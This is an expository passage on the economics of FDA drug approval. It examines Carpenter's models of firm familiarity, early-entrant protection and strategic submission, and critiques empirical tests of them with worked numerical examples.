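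The effect of staff turnover is harder to assess. When reviewers leave, the agency loses some of its knowledge of firms, which should reduce the advantage of familiarity. But a large firm's reputation among scientists and the public can partly replace that lost knowledge, while a small firm with a good record has nothing comparable. Carpenter therefore conjectures, without modelling it, that large firms may suffer less from high turnover.

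### Tests on approval times

Researchers knew before 2004 that some firms got faster decisions. *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) studied applications that the FDA reviewed and approved between 1990 and 1992. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, it found shorter reviews for firms that spent more of their resources on research and were less diversified. A later summary, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson, 2002), adds that larger firms, foreign firms and firms with more FDA experience also had faster reviews. Olson attributes this to reviewers treating such traits as signals of a firm's reputation or the quality of its application. Carpenter's claim is slightly different, since in his model familiarity can help even when two firms' drugs are equally good.

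GAO had access to unsuccessful applications, which most researchers could not see. Its 1995 study covered all 905 applications submitted from 1987 to 1994, but analysed outcomes only for those submitted by 1992. Among the 390 approvals, which took 26 months on average, the most experienced firms waited 4.4 months less than inexperienced firms with no ties to other applicants. The analysis controlled for the year, the type of drug and whether the FDA had given it priority.

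GAO also reported that applications from the most experienced firms were three times more likely to succeed, but this is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in probability. Before adjustment, the FDA approved 63% of applications from the most experienced firms and 41% from the least experienced.

These results are weak evidence for learning. GAO counted a firm as highly experienced if it submitted at least nine applications between 1987 and 1994, so some of the experience came after the decisions it was supposed to explain. Success may also have encouraged firms to submit more. And inexperienced firms did even better, by 6.5 months, if another applicant owned a significant stake in them. The FDA may have trusted the owner, or the owner may have known how to prepare an application. These firms accounted for only about 7% of the approvals.

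*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004), a working paper on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, is the most direct test. It too included drugs that the FDA had not approved, and leaving them out roughly halved the estimated effect of firm size. The main analysis used the 459 drugs with data on the firm's worldwide sales. An increase in sales from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion was associated with approval about two months faster.

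Allowing for the number of drugs each firm had submitted before reduced the estimated effect of size by about 30%. Allowing for mergers as well brought the reduction to 46–55%. Having about six more past submissions was associated with a three-month reduction in approval time. These estimates are averages, and the effect of size may have changed in 1992, when Congress made firms pay user fees towards the cost of review and the FDA accepted targets for its speed. The table therefore gives the estimated effect of size in each period. A value of −0.07 means that a firm with 2.7 times the sales waits about 7% less.

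| Drugs | Effect of sales alone | Effect after allowing for submissions and mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1992 law | −0.074 | −0.027 |
| After the 1992 law | −0.069 | −0.065 |

Before the law, familiarity could account for almost two-thirds of the large firms' advantage, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards, it accounted for very little. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the periods could be due to chance. But if it is real, familiarity does not explain why large firms still had faster approvals in the 1990s.

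Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, concluded by contrast that reviewers had become less responsive to differences among firms after the fees began. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995, only foreign ownership was still associated with faster reviews, and less strongly than before. The disagreement may come from the samples. Olson studied a shorter period and only approved drugs, and limiting the data of Carpenter and colleagues to approved drugs made firm size look less important.

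### Familiarity or capture?

Carpenter and colleagues also looked for signs of political influence. Firms that spent more on lobbying had faster approvals, but that association shrank by two-thirds and lost statistical significance when they controlled for the number of past submissions. Foreign firms, which cannot contribute directly to American campaigns, waited less time than domestic ones, and older firms waited longer than younger ones. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if established American companies simply bought quick decisions.

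The lobbying test is less decisive than it looks. The researchers applied lobbying data from 1997 and 1998 to drugs submitted as far back as 1979. They also point out that most drug-company lobbying is not about individual reviews. A firm with influence over a review might spend little on registered lobbying, so the result is evidence against only one channel of influence.

The number of past submissions is also an ambiguous measure, since it could reflect what the FDA has learned about a firm, what the firm has learned about the FDA, or how friendly the two have become. Carpenter and colleagues argue for the first because merged firms got approvals seven months faster, and two large companies learn little about dealing with regulators by merging. But a merger should also make the agency less certain about the new firm, as the researchers mention, so their account could have explained slower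 approvals about as easily as faster ones. In their fuller analyses, the extra benefit of past submissions for merged firms was no longer statistically significant.

Experienced firms may also submit better drugs. Carpenter and colleagues found that firms with more past submissions were more likely to receive a priority rating, which the FDA assigns before the review begins, while firms with larger sales were not. This is hard to explain as favouritism towards large firms, but either a trusted reputation or better products could explain it. Carpenter notes that only data on the drugs' actual quality could distinguish his theory from Olson's, and none of these studies had such data.

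Later work supports the broader idea that regulators use what they know about a firm. *Arbiter of Science*, a study of 839 applications approved between 1990 and 2004, found faster approval for firms with higher scientific status. The effect was stronger after a major product withdrawal, when an agency worried about its reputation would have most reason to seek reassurance. Status differs from familiarity, though, since a firm can have high scientific status and still be new to the FDA.

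The FDA sometimes takes longer to approve a drug when it knows more about existing treatments. *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (University of Texas at Austin, 2020) describes research by the management scholar Francisco Polidoro on 291 drugs approved over 35 years. Where the FDA had more information about existing drugs for a condition, more than half of the new ones took over 20 months to be approved, compared with 20% where it had less. Older drugs may give reviewers a stricter standard of comparison, or later drugs may meet less demand from patients. Either way, knowledge about a firm and knowledge about a disease can have opposite effects on how quickly the firm's next drug is approved.

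The tests make it unlikely that lobbying explains most of the large firms' advantage before 1992. To rule out the cultural capture that Kwak describes, researchers would still need to check whether reviewers take longer to review a familiar firm's next application after one of its drugs proves unexpectedly harmful.

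## Organised users and the advantage of the first product

Pressure from patients is another reason large firms may gain from a neutral regulator. Patients had almost no part in FDA decisions in the 1970s, but the AIDS protests of the 1980s showed that they could make the agency act faster. If patients press hardest when they have no other treatment, the first products to meet a need should be approved faster than later ones. Carpenter calls this early-entrant protection. He notes that large companies developed the first new drugs for AIDS, acute coronary syndrome and erectile dysfunction.

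### How pressure enters the payoff

In the 2004 model, a larger approval payoff, A, makes the regulator willing to accept more danger, so the drug should get approval sooner. Carpenter builds the payoff from six parts:

A = L × ψ × γ × U × P × ρ

- L is the number of people with the disease.
- ψ is the political multiplier, the number of citizens who will press the agency or its political overseers for each person with the disease. It can exceed 1 because relatives, friends and other allies also lobby.
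- γ is the share of sufferers whom the drug would help.
- U is the share whom no earlier drug has helped.
- P is a reduction for drugs that the regulator expects to approve later.
- ρ is the firm's own political clout.

The key assumption is that people stop lobbying once they have a drug that works for them, even if a better or cheaper one is on its way. Carpenter argues that patients blame the manufacturer for a high price, not the FDA. Patients angry at the price of AZT, the first AIDS drug, protested at the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400 a year. Carpenter also knew of no case where the FDA had cited price competition as a reason to approve or reject a drug.

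Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, the multiplier is 2, the firms have no special clout (ρ = 1) and the regulator expects no later drugs (P = 1). Each drug helps half the people who take it. The first drug yields a payoff of 100,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 100,000. It leaves half the sufferers without a treatment, so the second yields 50,000 and the third 25,000. Even a second drug that helped 80% of users would yield only 80,000, because half the sufferers would no longer want one.

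The first drug loses its protection if it helps too few sufferers. If it helps 10% of them and the second drug helps 90%, the payoffs are 20,000 for the first and 162,000 for the second. The second drug has the larger payoff only if γ₂(1 − γ₁) is greater than γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the shares of sufferers helped by the first and second drugs. If the first drug helps at least half of sufferers, no second drug can meet that condition.

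These figures depend on some simplifications. If half of the people a drug helped kept lobbying, the second and third drugs in the original example would yield 75,000 and 56,250, so the first would have a smaller advantage. The figures also depend on a new drug working equally well in patients whom earlier drugs didn't help. A second drug very similar to the first might help the same half of the sufferers and so add nothing, while one that worked differently might help the other half and be worth as much as the first.

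Expected future drugs can reverse the advantage. Suppose the regulator is reviewing the first drug and already expects the second, which helps 80%. P is then 1 − 0.8 × q, where q is the probability of approving the second drug, discounted for the delay. If q is 50%, P is 0.6 and the first drug yields only 60,000, less than the 80,000 from the second. Any q above 25% puts the second drug ahead. This part of the model is hard to believe as an account of pressure. Patients with no treatment are unlikely to lobby less just because a better drug may arrive in a few years.

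### From payoffs to waiting times

Carpenter derives three main results for drugs that are equally dangerous:

- **Proposition 6.** If successive drugs for a disease have the same expected quality, each should wait longer than the one before, and the largest increase should come between the first and the second.
- **Proposition 7.** A later drug can match an earlier one's approval time only if it works better, and even that may not be enough.
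- **Proposition 8.** If drugs improve over time, but by smaller and smaller steps, some early drug should still get faster approval than all those that follow it. If the first drug is good enough, every later one should wait longer than its predecessor.

A drug other than the first can benefit under Proposition 8. If the first drug helps 10% and the second 90%, even a perfect third drug would yield only 18,000, so the second has the advantage.

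A firm's clout multiplies the whole payoff. Doubling every firm's clout would raise the payoffs from the first two drugs in the original example to 200,000 and 100,000, and double the gap between them to 100,000. Doubling only the first firm's clout would widen the gap to 150,000. This is why Carpenter expects capture and user pressure to reinforce each other. He also claims that the protection of early entrants grows with every other part of the payoff, which would include how well users organise.

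That is true of payoffs but not necessarily of waiting times. In his proofs, Carpenter uses a simplified formula for the expected wait, 1/(δA − μ), where δ is the discount rate and μ the drug's danger. The table applies this formula to the original example, assuming μ is a tenth of δA for the first drug. It gives each wait as a multiple of the first drug's wait when the multiplier is 2.

| | First drug | Second drug | Third drug |
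|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, multiplier of 2 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Wait, multiplier of 2 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| Payoff, multiplier of 4 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Wait, multiplier of 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The wait increases more between the second and third drugs than between the first and second, contrary to the last part of Proposition 6. Doubling the multiplier doubles the differences in payoff but reduces the difference in waiting time between the first and third drugs from 5 to about 1.8. Pressure can do little to speed up a review that is already short, but it can help a drug that would otherwise wait for years. The model therefore implies that how well users are organised affects the first product's advantage, but not that better organisation must increase it.

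### Telling user pressure from capture

Capture could also protect early entrants, since an established firm might persuade a regulator to delay its rivals. In Carpenter's model, however, the first product's advantage depends on how well users organise, rather than producers. The advantage should also be larger when the first product works well, because fewer people still need another, and smaller when the regulator expects many new products soon. Capture theory makes none of these predictions. A captured regulator would have at least as much reason to protect the maker of a weak first drug, which has more to fear from competitors.

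AIDS is the usual example of user pressure. Protesters crowded the FDA's headquarters while it was considering the drug ddI, and the agency approved it quickly. This is good evidence that organised patients can speed up a review, but not that they stop lobbying once they have a treatment, because AZT was already available. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless treat AIDS as the archetype of early-entrant protection. They report that pressure weakened considerably after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and that later drugs took longer to be approved, at least until 1992, although some were arguably better. The ddI protests are consistent with the model if AZT helped few patients, but someone would have to measure how many it helped before using the case as a test.

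### Patient groups, newspapers and order of entry

In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that, after controlling for clinical factors, reviews were shorter for drugs that treated diseases with more media coverage and a wealthier leading patient organisation. Review times also varied with the number of organisations, but the relationship was not linear. The party and ideology of the president, Congress and its oversight committees had no detectable effect. He concluded that political influence reaches the FDA mainly through groups and media that make a disease prominent.

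In a 2004 working paper, Carpenter and colleagues found that an extra 289 *Washington Post* stories mentioning a disease, which is one standard deviation, was associated with drug approval 8.7 months sooner. They measured coverage around the time of submission, so a quick approval can hardly have caused the coverage. But journalists may write more about a disease when research on it is going well, and better drugs from that research would also be approved faster.

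Two other results fit the model less well. The number of sufferers had no detectable effect on approval times, although the payoff in the model is proportional to it. The researchers lacked data on many diseases and lost about 35% of their sample, so they may have missed a real effect. Rich patient organisations were associated with faster approval only for later drugs. The researchers inferred that groups such as the American Heart Association matter less for the first drug for a heart-rhythm disorder than for the twentieth drug for high blood pressure. They had expected order of entry to matter more where political demand was strong, but this result is closer to the opposite. It agrees with the waiting times in the table but is hard to reconcile with the assumption that patients stop lobbying. Most people with high blood pressure would have had a workable drug long before the twentieth.

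Order of entry itself had a modest effect. Each earlier drug for the same disease added about 0.2 months to the wait, so the tenth drug waited about two months longer than the first. The effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for broad categories of disease. They argue that these categories are too crude, and that the FDA mostly sets priorities between diseases. Drugs in crowded categories may instead take longer for some unrelated reason.

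*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by Carpenter, Zucker and five colleagues, is a larger test, covering 1,080 drugs that firms submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later entrants waited longer for approval, both over the whole period and in many subsamples. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with a 3.6-month longer wait. The effect varied with the characteristics of the disease but not with those of the firm, which favours user pressure over capture as the explanation. The effect was stronger after the 1962 law, and the user fees that began in 1992 did not change it.

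This is the best evidence for early-entrant protection in drugs, but it does not fully isolate the effect of user pressure. The sample leaves out unapproved drugs, an omission that had distorted estimates of the effect of firm size. Existing drugs might also give reviewers a stricter standard of comparison, as the University of Texas research suggests. Later drugs would then wait longer even if nobody lobbied.

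Carpenter also cites a 2002 study by the economist Margaret Kyle, which found that drugs with fewer predecessors in a market were more likely to enter it and entered sooner. This is weaker evidence about regulators, because firms also decide when and where to launch, and a crowded market offers less profit. Kyle's *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (2003) found that price controls substantially affected the launch of new drugs around the world. Much of the variation in timing is therefore unrelated to approval.

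### Why the first medical devices wait longer

The economist Ariel Stern found the opposite pattern for high-risk medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she reports that the first device in a category spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than those that followed. She estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be the first to enter a category. An earlier version, in her *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers approvals from 1977 to 2007 and contrasts devices with drugs, where the second entrant waited just over a week longer than the first.

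Stern attributes the delay to uncertainty about what an application should contain, not to unfamiliar technology. In 1984 the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms. From 1997 it put some redesigned models into new categories. The first device in each new category took longer to approve, although reviewers already understood the technology. Once the FDA published its criteria for a type of device, review times fell by 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for intravascular stents, 4.9 for catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue and 2.8 for heart valves, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

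Stern's result is compatible with early-entrant protection. In Carpenter's model, the regulator knows from the start how to interpret the trials. This is roughly true of new drugs, because the FDA has used much the same kinds of trial for decades. With a new kind of device, the agency and the firm first have to work out which tests to run, and later firms benefit from the answer. If working out the tests adds more time than patients can save by lobbying, the pioneer waits longest even when demand for its device is strong.

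Stern's pioneers are also not always early entrants in Carpenter's sense. The first defibrillator in a new category served patients who could already get an older device, so Carpenter's model gives no reason to expect a quick decision. A closer test would compare devices by the medical need they meet rather than by category. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, identified 27 devices for unmet needs that the FDA approved after priority review between January 2006 and August 2013. Comparing devices like these with later rivals would show whether need speeds up approval.

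The device result still counts against the model's generality. Carpenter speculates that early-entrant protection could apply to air routes, alcohol licences and even journal articles. A town might license its first microbrewery sooner than its second microbrewery or its tenth Italian restaurant. Stern's work suggests that this should happen only where the regulator already knows how to assess the product. Her comparison may even understate the difficulty of going first. As she noted in a discussion on IGERT Video Hall, a site for doctoral research, it covers only devices that eventually won approval, so it leaves out pioneers that gave up.

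### Accountability or a second kind of capture

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. The agency's outside advisers had voted against the drug after hearing emotional testimony from families. MedShadow's *Patient Advocacy Groups* quotes Debra Miller, the founder of one patient group, on the risk of a Type II error. She said the worst outcome would be to refuse the drug and learn that it worked "after we've lost a generation of boys".

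Critics thought the FDA was about to make a Type I error. In Proto (2017), Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, and Gregg Gonsalves, a former AIDS activist, argue that companies sometimes use patients' stories to win hasty approval for doubtful drugs. Project On Government Oversight's *Drug Money* reports that many of the groups the FDA consults have ties to the industry, which makes this worry more serious. Advocacy groups deny that companies use them as pawns, and the FDA insists that it based the eteplirsen decision on science.

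The payoff formula helps to separate accountability from favouritism. The number of sufferers, the share a drug would help and the share with no alternative all measure need, and a regulator that served the public would also count them. The political multiplier does not measure need. Suppose that two diseases each have 100,000 sufferers and a first drug that helps half of them. If the multiplier is 2 for one disease and 0.5 for the other, the payoffs are 100,000 and 25,000. The second group then waits longer only because fewer people lobby for it.

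Organisation may partly reflect need, since desperate patients have more reason to organise. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by David Dranove and David Meltzer, which found that, well before AIDS, the FDA approved drugs faster for more important diseases. In Carpenter and colleagues' own data, however, media coverage was associated with faster approval, while neither the death rate nor the number of sufferers had a detectable effect. On that evidence, the FDA responded more to a disease's prominence than to how many people it affected or killed. That is unequal treatment but not capture by industry, and it would be capture by activists, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, only if activists repeatedly moved decisions away from the public interest.

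Patients who demand a drug bear much of its risk, whereas the beneficiaries of the oil quotas Stigler described passed the cost to everyone else. But people who never lobbied will also take the drug, insurers will pay for it, and reviewers who hurry one application have less time for others.

Patients know better than officials how much risk they would accept and which symptoms they most want to relieve, so a regulator that lowers its approval standard, k, for a fatal disease on their advice is being accountable to them. But their testimony is much weaker evidence of whether a drug works. If the regulator approves a drug whose trial results fall short even of the lower standard, it has given in to pressure.

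## How firms decide what the regulator sees

Firms drop most new drugs before the FDA rules on them. Of the 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable records, firms had submitted only 2,789, about one in six. A firm that expects a refusal may never apply, so a regulator's standards help determine its own caseload, which is called an endogenous agenda. Carpenter's 2004 model leaves out the firm's choice of whether to apply. Because of that choice, a regulator's error rate depends on what firms submit as well as on how carefully it decides.

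### The game

The 2007 model has one regulator and one firm with one product. The product is either a high type, with a starting record equivalent to s successes in n trials, or a low type, with s − 1 successes in n. The firm knows which it has. The regulator knows only the probability, p, that it is the high type. Play then runs as follows:

1. The firm tests the product, submits it or withdraws it. A test costs c and either succeeds or fails, and everyone sees the result.
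2. After one test, the firm has the same three options.
3. After two tests, it must submit or withdraw.
4. If the firm submits, it pays a further cost, d, and the regulator accepts or rejects the product.

As before, the firm gains x from an approval and the regulator gains x − k. Carpenter and Ting restrict the standard to values between s/n and (s + 1)/(n + 2), so no product is good enough without a test. A high-type product is good enough once it has a success, even if it also has a failure, while a low-type product needs two successes.

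In this model, a product is "good" if its expected quality, given everything the firm knows, is above k, and "bad" if it is below k. A Type I error is the approval of a bad product. A regulator that knew the firm's starting estimate would never make this error, so every error in the model comes from the firm's private information.

### Why the regulator rejects at random

Suppose that, of 1,000 products, 200 are high types that start with 3 successes in 10 and 800 are low types that start with 2 in 10. The regulator's standard for expected quality is 0.32, a test costs 0.002 and a submission costs 0.15. On average, the first test succeeds for 60 high types and 160 low types. Success raises their expected quality to 4/11 (0.364) and 3/11 (0.273) respectively, so the regulator would like to approve the 60 and refuse the 160.

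The regulator cannot rely on a fixed rule. If it approved every product with one success, all 220 firms would submit, and the average quality would be 0.298, which is too low. If only the high types submitted, the regulator would approve them all, but then the low types would submit too.

In the **early-submission equilibrium**, both sides solve this by being unpredictable. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.) All 60 high types submit. Each low type with a success submits with a probability of about 0.35 and otherwise tests again. About 55 low types therefore submit, making up 48% of the pool and bringing its average quality to exactly 0.32. At that average, the regulator does equally well by approving or rejecting, so it is willing to approve some submissions and reject others.

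How many it rejects depends on the low-type firm's alternative. If that firm tests again, it has a 3/11 chance of a second success, which would guarantee approval for a product now worth 4/12. After the costs, this is worth

3/11 × (4/12 − 0.15) − 0.002 = 0.048

Submitting at once is worth 3/11 times the chance of approval, minus 0.15. The two are equal when the chance of approval is 72.6%, so the regulator must reject about 27% of early submissions. If it rejected fewer, every low type would submit, and if it rejected more, none would. In general, the probability of rejection is

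(n − s + 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 1)c/s − (n − s + 1)d/s

High types prefer to submit at these odds, since submitting is worth 0.114 to them and testing again only 0.095.

About 35% of early submissions are therefore bad products that the regulator approves, and another 14% are good products that it refuses. Because it rejects at random, the approved products have the same mix as the submissions, and their average quality is also 0.32. This is why approved products often only just meet the standard. The regulator can discourage some weak submissions, but firms keep submitting weak products until approval is barely worthwhile.

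Rejection can be random without officials deliberately randomizing, as long as firms cannot predict the decision, perhaps because reviewers differ. The assumption that the regulator must accept or reject outright is less realistic. A regulator that could order another test, as the FDA can, would have a better option than rejecting good and bad products alike.

### When nobody submits early

The same numbers also allow a **late-submission equilibrium**, in which the regulator rejects anything submitted after a single test. This policy sustains itself because, when no firm submits early, the regulator has no reason to treat an early submission as a sign of a high type. It keeps its initial 20% estimate, which gives a product with one success an expected quality of 0.291, and rejects it. All 220 firms with a success therefore test again.

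Firms that succeed twice win approval. A high-type firm with one success and one failure always submits, since its expected quality is 4/12. A low-type firm with a success followed by a failure submits about 6% of the time, and the regulator rejects 40% of submissions with that record.

Products that fail their first test follow the same path in both equilibria. Firms retest all 140 high types but only 40 of the 640 low types. About 38 of the high types and 7 of the low types then pass, and firms submit them. The regulator approves 64% of these submissions. The table shows the expected totals.

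| Out of 1,000 products | Early-submission equilibrium | Late-submission equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after one test | 84 | 0 |
| Approved after two tests | 58 | 122 |
| Bad products approved | 45 | 9 |
| Good products refused | 30 | 29 |
| Good products delayed by a second test | 0 | 60 |

With these numbers, late submission looks much better because it avoids most of the bad approvals while refusing about the same number of good products. Even the high-type firms do slightly better, because a success followed by a failure still gives them a fair chance of approval. But the model assumes that nobody minds waiting. Carpenter and Ting count the 60 delayed products as Type II errors, and patients who needed one of them might well prefer the other equilibrium.

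The 2007 paper does not specify whether to expect early or late submission when both are possible. An earlier version, Carpenter and Ting's *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (2004), assumed that firms submit early whenever that outcome is possible, largely because that case is more interesting to study. Late submission is the only possible outcome when the submission cost is too low relative to the test cost and high types are rare. Early submission is the only possible outcome when high types are so common that the regulator would approve every product with one success.

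### Why test costs have opposite effects

Carpenter and Ting assume that large firms can test more cheaply because they have run similar trials before and can spread the cost. The next table compares a firm that pays 0.001 per test with one that pays 0.0035. These two costs span most of the range the model allows in this example. The error rate is the share of submissions that are bad products and win approval.

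| | Test cost 0.001 | Test cost 0.0035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval after one success | 73% | 72% |
| Error rate after one success | 0.350 | 0.346 |
| Chance of approval after a failure, then a success | 62% | 68% |
| Error rate after a failure, then a success | 0.100 | 0.108 |

After one successful test, a firm with a bad product can submit it for approval or pay for another test. If tests are expensive, submitting right away is more attractive, so the regulator has to reject more often to discourage it. As a result, the regulator approves fewer bad products but also fewer good ones.

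After a failure, a low-type firm cannot win approval without paying for another test. A high test cost directly discourages these firms from retesting, so the regulator can approve more of the submissions that show a success. Low types still make up 16% of these submissions, the share that keeps average quality at 0.32, so more bad products win approval as total approvals rise.

Type I errors should be more common for large firms among products with short development, and for small firms among products with long development. The predictions are reversed for Type II errors, because the regulator makes fewer of them when it approves more products.

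This could help to distinguish capture from neutral regulation. Either could explain a higher approval rate for large firms after short development, but favouritism towards large firms would not explain a higher rate for small firms after long development. However, the error rates in the worked case change by less than one percentage point, which would be very hard to detect in real decisions.

### How a standard changes the agenda

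If the regulator raises its standard, k, from 0.32 to 0.325, its approval rate for early submissions does not change, because k does not appear in the formula for rejection. Instead, the firms adjust. A low type with one success now submits with a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.35, and after a failure only 3.6% of low types pay for a second test, down from 6.3%. The early error rate falls from 0.35 to 0.31, while the share of submissions that are good but refused rises from 14% to 16%. The approval rate alone would not show these effects of the stricter standard.

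Raising the submission cost from 0.15 to 0.16 reduces early rejections from 27% to 25%. A firm that submits now pays the cost for certain, whereas one that tests again pays it only if the test succeeds. A higher cost therefore discourages weak early submissions, so the regulator can approve more, which leads to more Type I errors and fewer Type II errors. Carpenter and Ting infer that consumer-safety groups should want high standards and low submission costs, while disease advocates should want the reverse. Wanting higher submission costs would be an odd position for a patient group, and they offer no evidence that any group has taken it.

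### Tests on FDA approvals

To test the predictions about Type I errors, in which the FDA approves a drug it should have refused, Carpenter and Ting used serious label changes after approval as a sign of error. Half of the 196 drugs in their sample, all approved between 1976 and 1985, had at least one such change. They measured the severity of the error by the number of lines used to describe the changes in a 1990 GAO report.

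One study compared the FDA's decisions on 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards with what happened in other highly developed countries. It found that 6.1% of the drugs were withdrawn in at least one of those countries, and 2.9% had failed to enter five or more of those markets.

The number of drugs a firm had previously taken into human trials served as an inverse measure of its test costs. Carpenter and Ting then split the drugs by the firm's experience and by the length of development. This produced the following results for large firms:

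| | Short development | Long development |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction as experience increases | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Label changes | More, but only with the stricter definition of "short" | Fewer |
| Foreign withdrawals | No clear effect | Fewer |

The result was clearest for large firms' drugs that took more than 120 months to develop, where one standard deviation more experience was associated with a foreign withdrawal rate 9 percentage points lower, enough to eliminate nearly all such withdrawals. Experience had no detectable effect among small firms, as Carpenter and Ting had predicted.

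Carpenter and Ting also tested the effect of submission costs, using the 1992 law that introduced user fees. The fee for a typical application was $573,500 in 2004, but the FDA estimated that a company might earn $10 million for each extra month on the market. Because the law also sped up reviews, they treated it as a cut in the overall cost of submitting. Shorter expected approval times were associated with fewer errors, which fits their model and contradicts the common fear that faster review lets more bad drugs through. The association was statistically significant only when errors were measured by failure to enter foreign markets, not by withdrawals.

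### How much the tests can show

Some of the groups are very small, and the best evidence that experienced firms have more errors after short development comes from 18 drugs. When the cut-off for "short" moves from 72 months to 96, the group grows to 34 drugs and the effect almost disappears. The cut-offs also differ between the datasets, so a drug that took 100 months to develop counts as long in one and short in the other. Carpenter and Ting report trying many other cut-offs, but they show only a few of the results.

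The evidence for long development is stronger, because the effect has the same sign in both datasets, but it is not overwhelming. The 9-point estimate is only just statistically significant at the 5% level, and a simpler linear analysis of the same group gives an effect of about 6 points, which is not significant at that level. Both estimates are far larger than anything in the worked case. Experienced firms may simply be better at managing long and difficult trials, which would reduce errors without any strategic behaviour.

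The prediction that experience has no effect in small firms requires two conditions that the same firm cannot satisfy. For experience to have no effect after short development, tests must be too expensive, relative to submission, for a high type to submit early. For it to have no effect after long development, costs must be high enough to make every low type quit after one failure, but the paper notes that costs this high also make high types willing to submit early. In any case, failing to find an effect in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists.

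All three measures of error are indirect. A label change may show that the FDA learned something new after approval, not that it should have refused the drug. Half of the drugs it approved in a decade later had label changes, and surely not all of those approvals were mistakes. Large firms may also sell to more patients, so rare side effects are discovered sooner. Label changes are at least not trivial for firms, since Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2021) estimate in *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* that they cost a firm between $569 million and $882 million on average. Failure to enter foreign markets is harder to interpret because, as Kyle found, firms often choose not to launch a drug where prices are low.

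The data also cover only approved drugs, whereas the model predicts the share of all submissions that are both bad and approved. In the worked case, 48% of early approvals are bad whether a test costs 0.001 or 0.0035, because random rejection doesn't change the mix of good and bad drugs. Test costs could still change the share of all approved drugs that are bad, by changing how many come from each kind of development history. But that effect would be weaker than the one Carpenter and Ting derived, so their data are poorly suited to finding it.

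The result on submission costs depends on how one reads the 1992 law. In 2004, Carpenter and Ting considered that the law's user fee might raise submission costs, though probably by too little to matter. If the law raised costs on balance, the same finding would count against the model. The finding also rests on changes over time, and they acknowledge that better methods of detecting hazards could have reduced errors in the same years.

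Together, the tests modestly support the idea that errors depend jointly on a firm's experience and the length of development, but they do not establish the reversal. The 2004 paper summarised its prediction as more Type I errors for large firms, although its formulas already implied the opposite for some late submissions. A new test would be more convincing if researchers fixed the cut-offs in advance and included refused applications.

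### When bad news makes other firms give up

If firms decide what to submit by predicting how the regulator will respond, a harsh decision about one company's drug should make other companies reconsider theirs. Critics of the FDA have long argued that regulation deters useful drugs in this way. The usual evidence for this claim is weak, because a project that ends after a regulatory decision might have ended anyway.

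In *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, Carpenter gets around this problem by using surprise bad news from the FDA. He followed more than 15,000 drug projects from 1989 to 2003 and measured each piece of news by how far the affected company's share price fell. A sudden fall suggests that investors had not expected the news, so other firms could hardly have adjusted to it beforehand. When the price fell by 10%, the rate at which all other firms discontinued projects rose by 3–4% in that month and the next. For example, a normal monthly rate of 2% would rise to about 2.07%. The effect was larger when the news was an advisory committee decision or a request for more data.

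This is better evidence of an endogenous agenda than the tests on errors, because it shows firms changing their plans before they submit anything. But the surprise only helps establish that the news came before the changes, not what firms learned from it. An FDA refusal may indicate that the agency has become stricter or that a type of drug is dangerous. It may also make investors less willing to fund drug development in general.

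Firms respond to scientific news even when the regulator has made no decision. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies with drugs in phase 2 trials reacted when a competitor abandoned its project. If the competitor's drug used the same technology, they became 23% more likely to drop their own. If it also targeted the same disease, the rate more than doubled. When the competitor was working on the same disease with a different technology, there was no effect on average, even though its exit left more of the market to the others.

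Comparing the two studies gives some support to Carpenter's interpretation, because news about the regulator should affect more projects than news about one technology. Krieger found a negligible average effect when counting competitors' failures of every kind together, whereas Carpenter found an effect across all other firms' projects. The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies cover different years and measure news differently. A more direct test would check whether an FDA refusal also affects projects that go to the same group of reviewers but share neither a disease nor a technology with the refused drug.

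However, Carpenter also found that when a company unexpectedly abandoned a drug and the FDA seemed to be part of the reason, the remaining firms became less likely to give up. They may have seen an opening in the market. The 2007 model cannot include this possibility because it has only one firm.

Warnings about drugs already on sale also affect what firms develop. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) examined the FDA's public health advisories, which announce newly discovered risks. After an advisory, firms that were developing a drug in the same area, but had none on the market, started fewer projects and fewer late-stage trials there. The company whose drug received the warning was more likely to buy a replacement from another firm. So the FDA's actions after approval also shape its later caseload. The warnings can reduce demand for other drugs in the same class, which would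 be reason enough for firms to look elsewhere. The findings are not evidence that firms were anticipating a stricter standard, since Krieger and colleagues chose these warnings partly because they reveal nothing new about standards.

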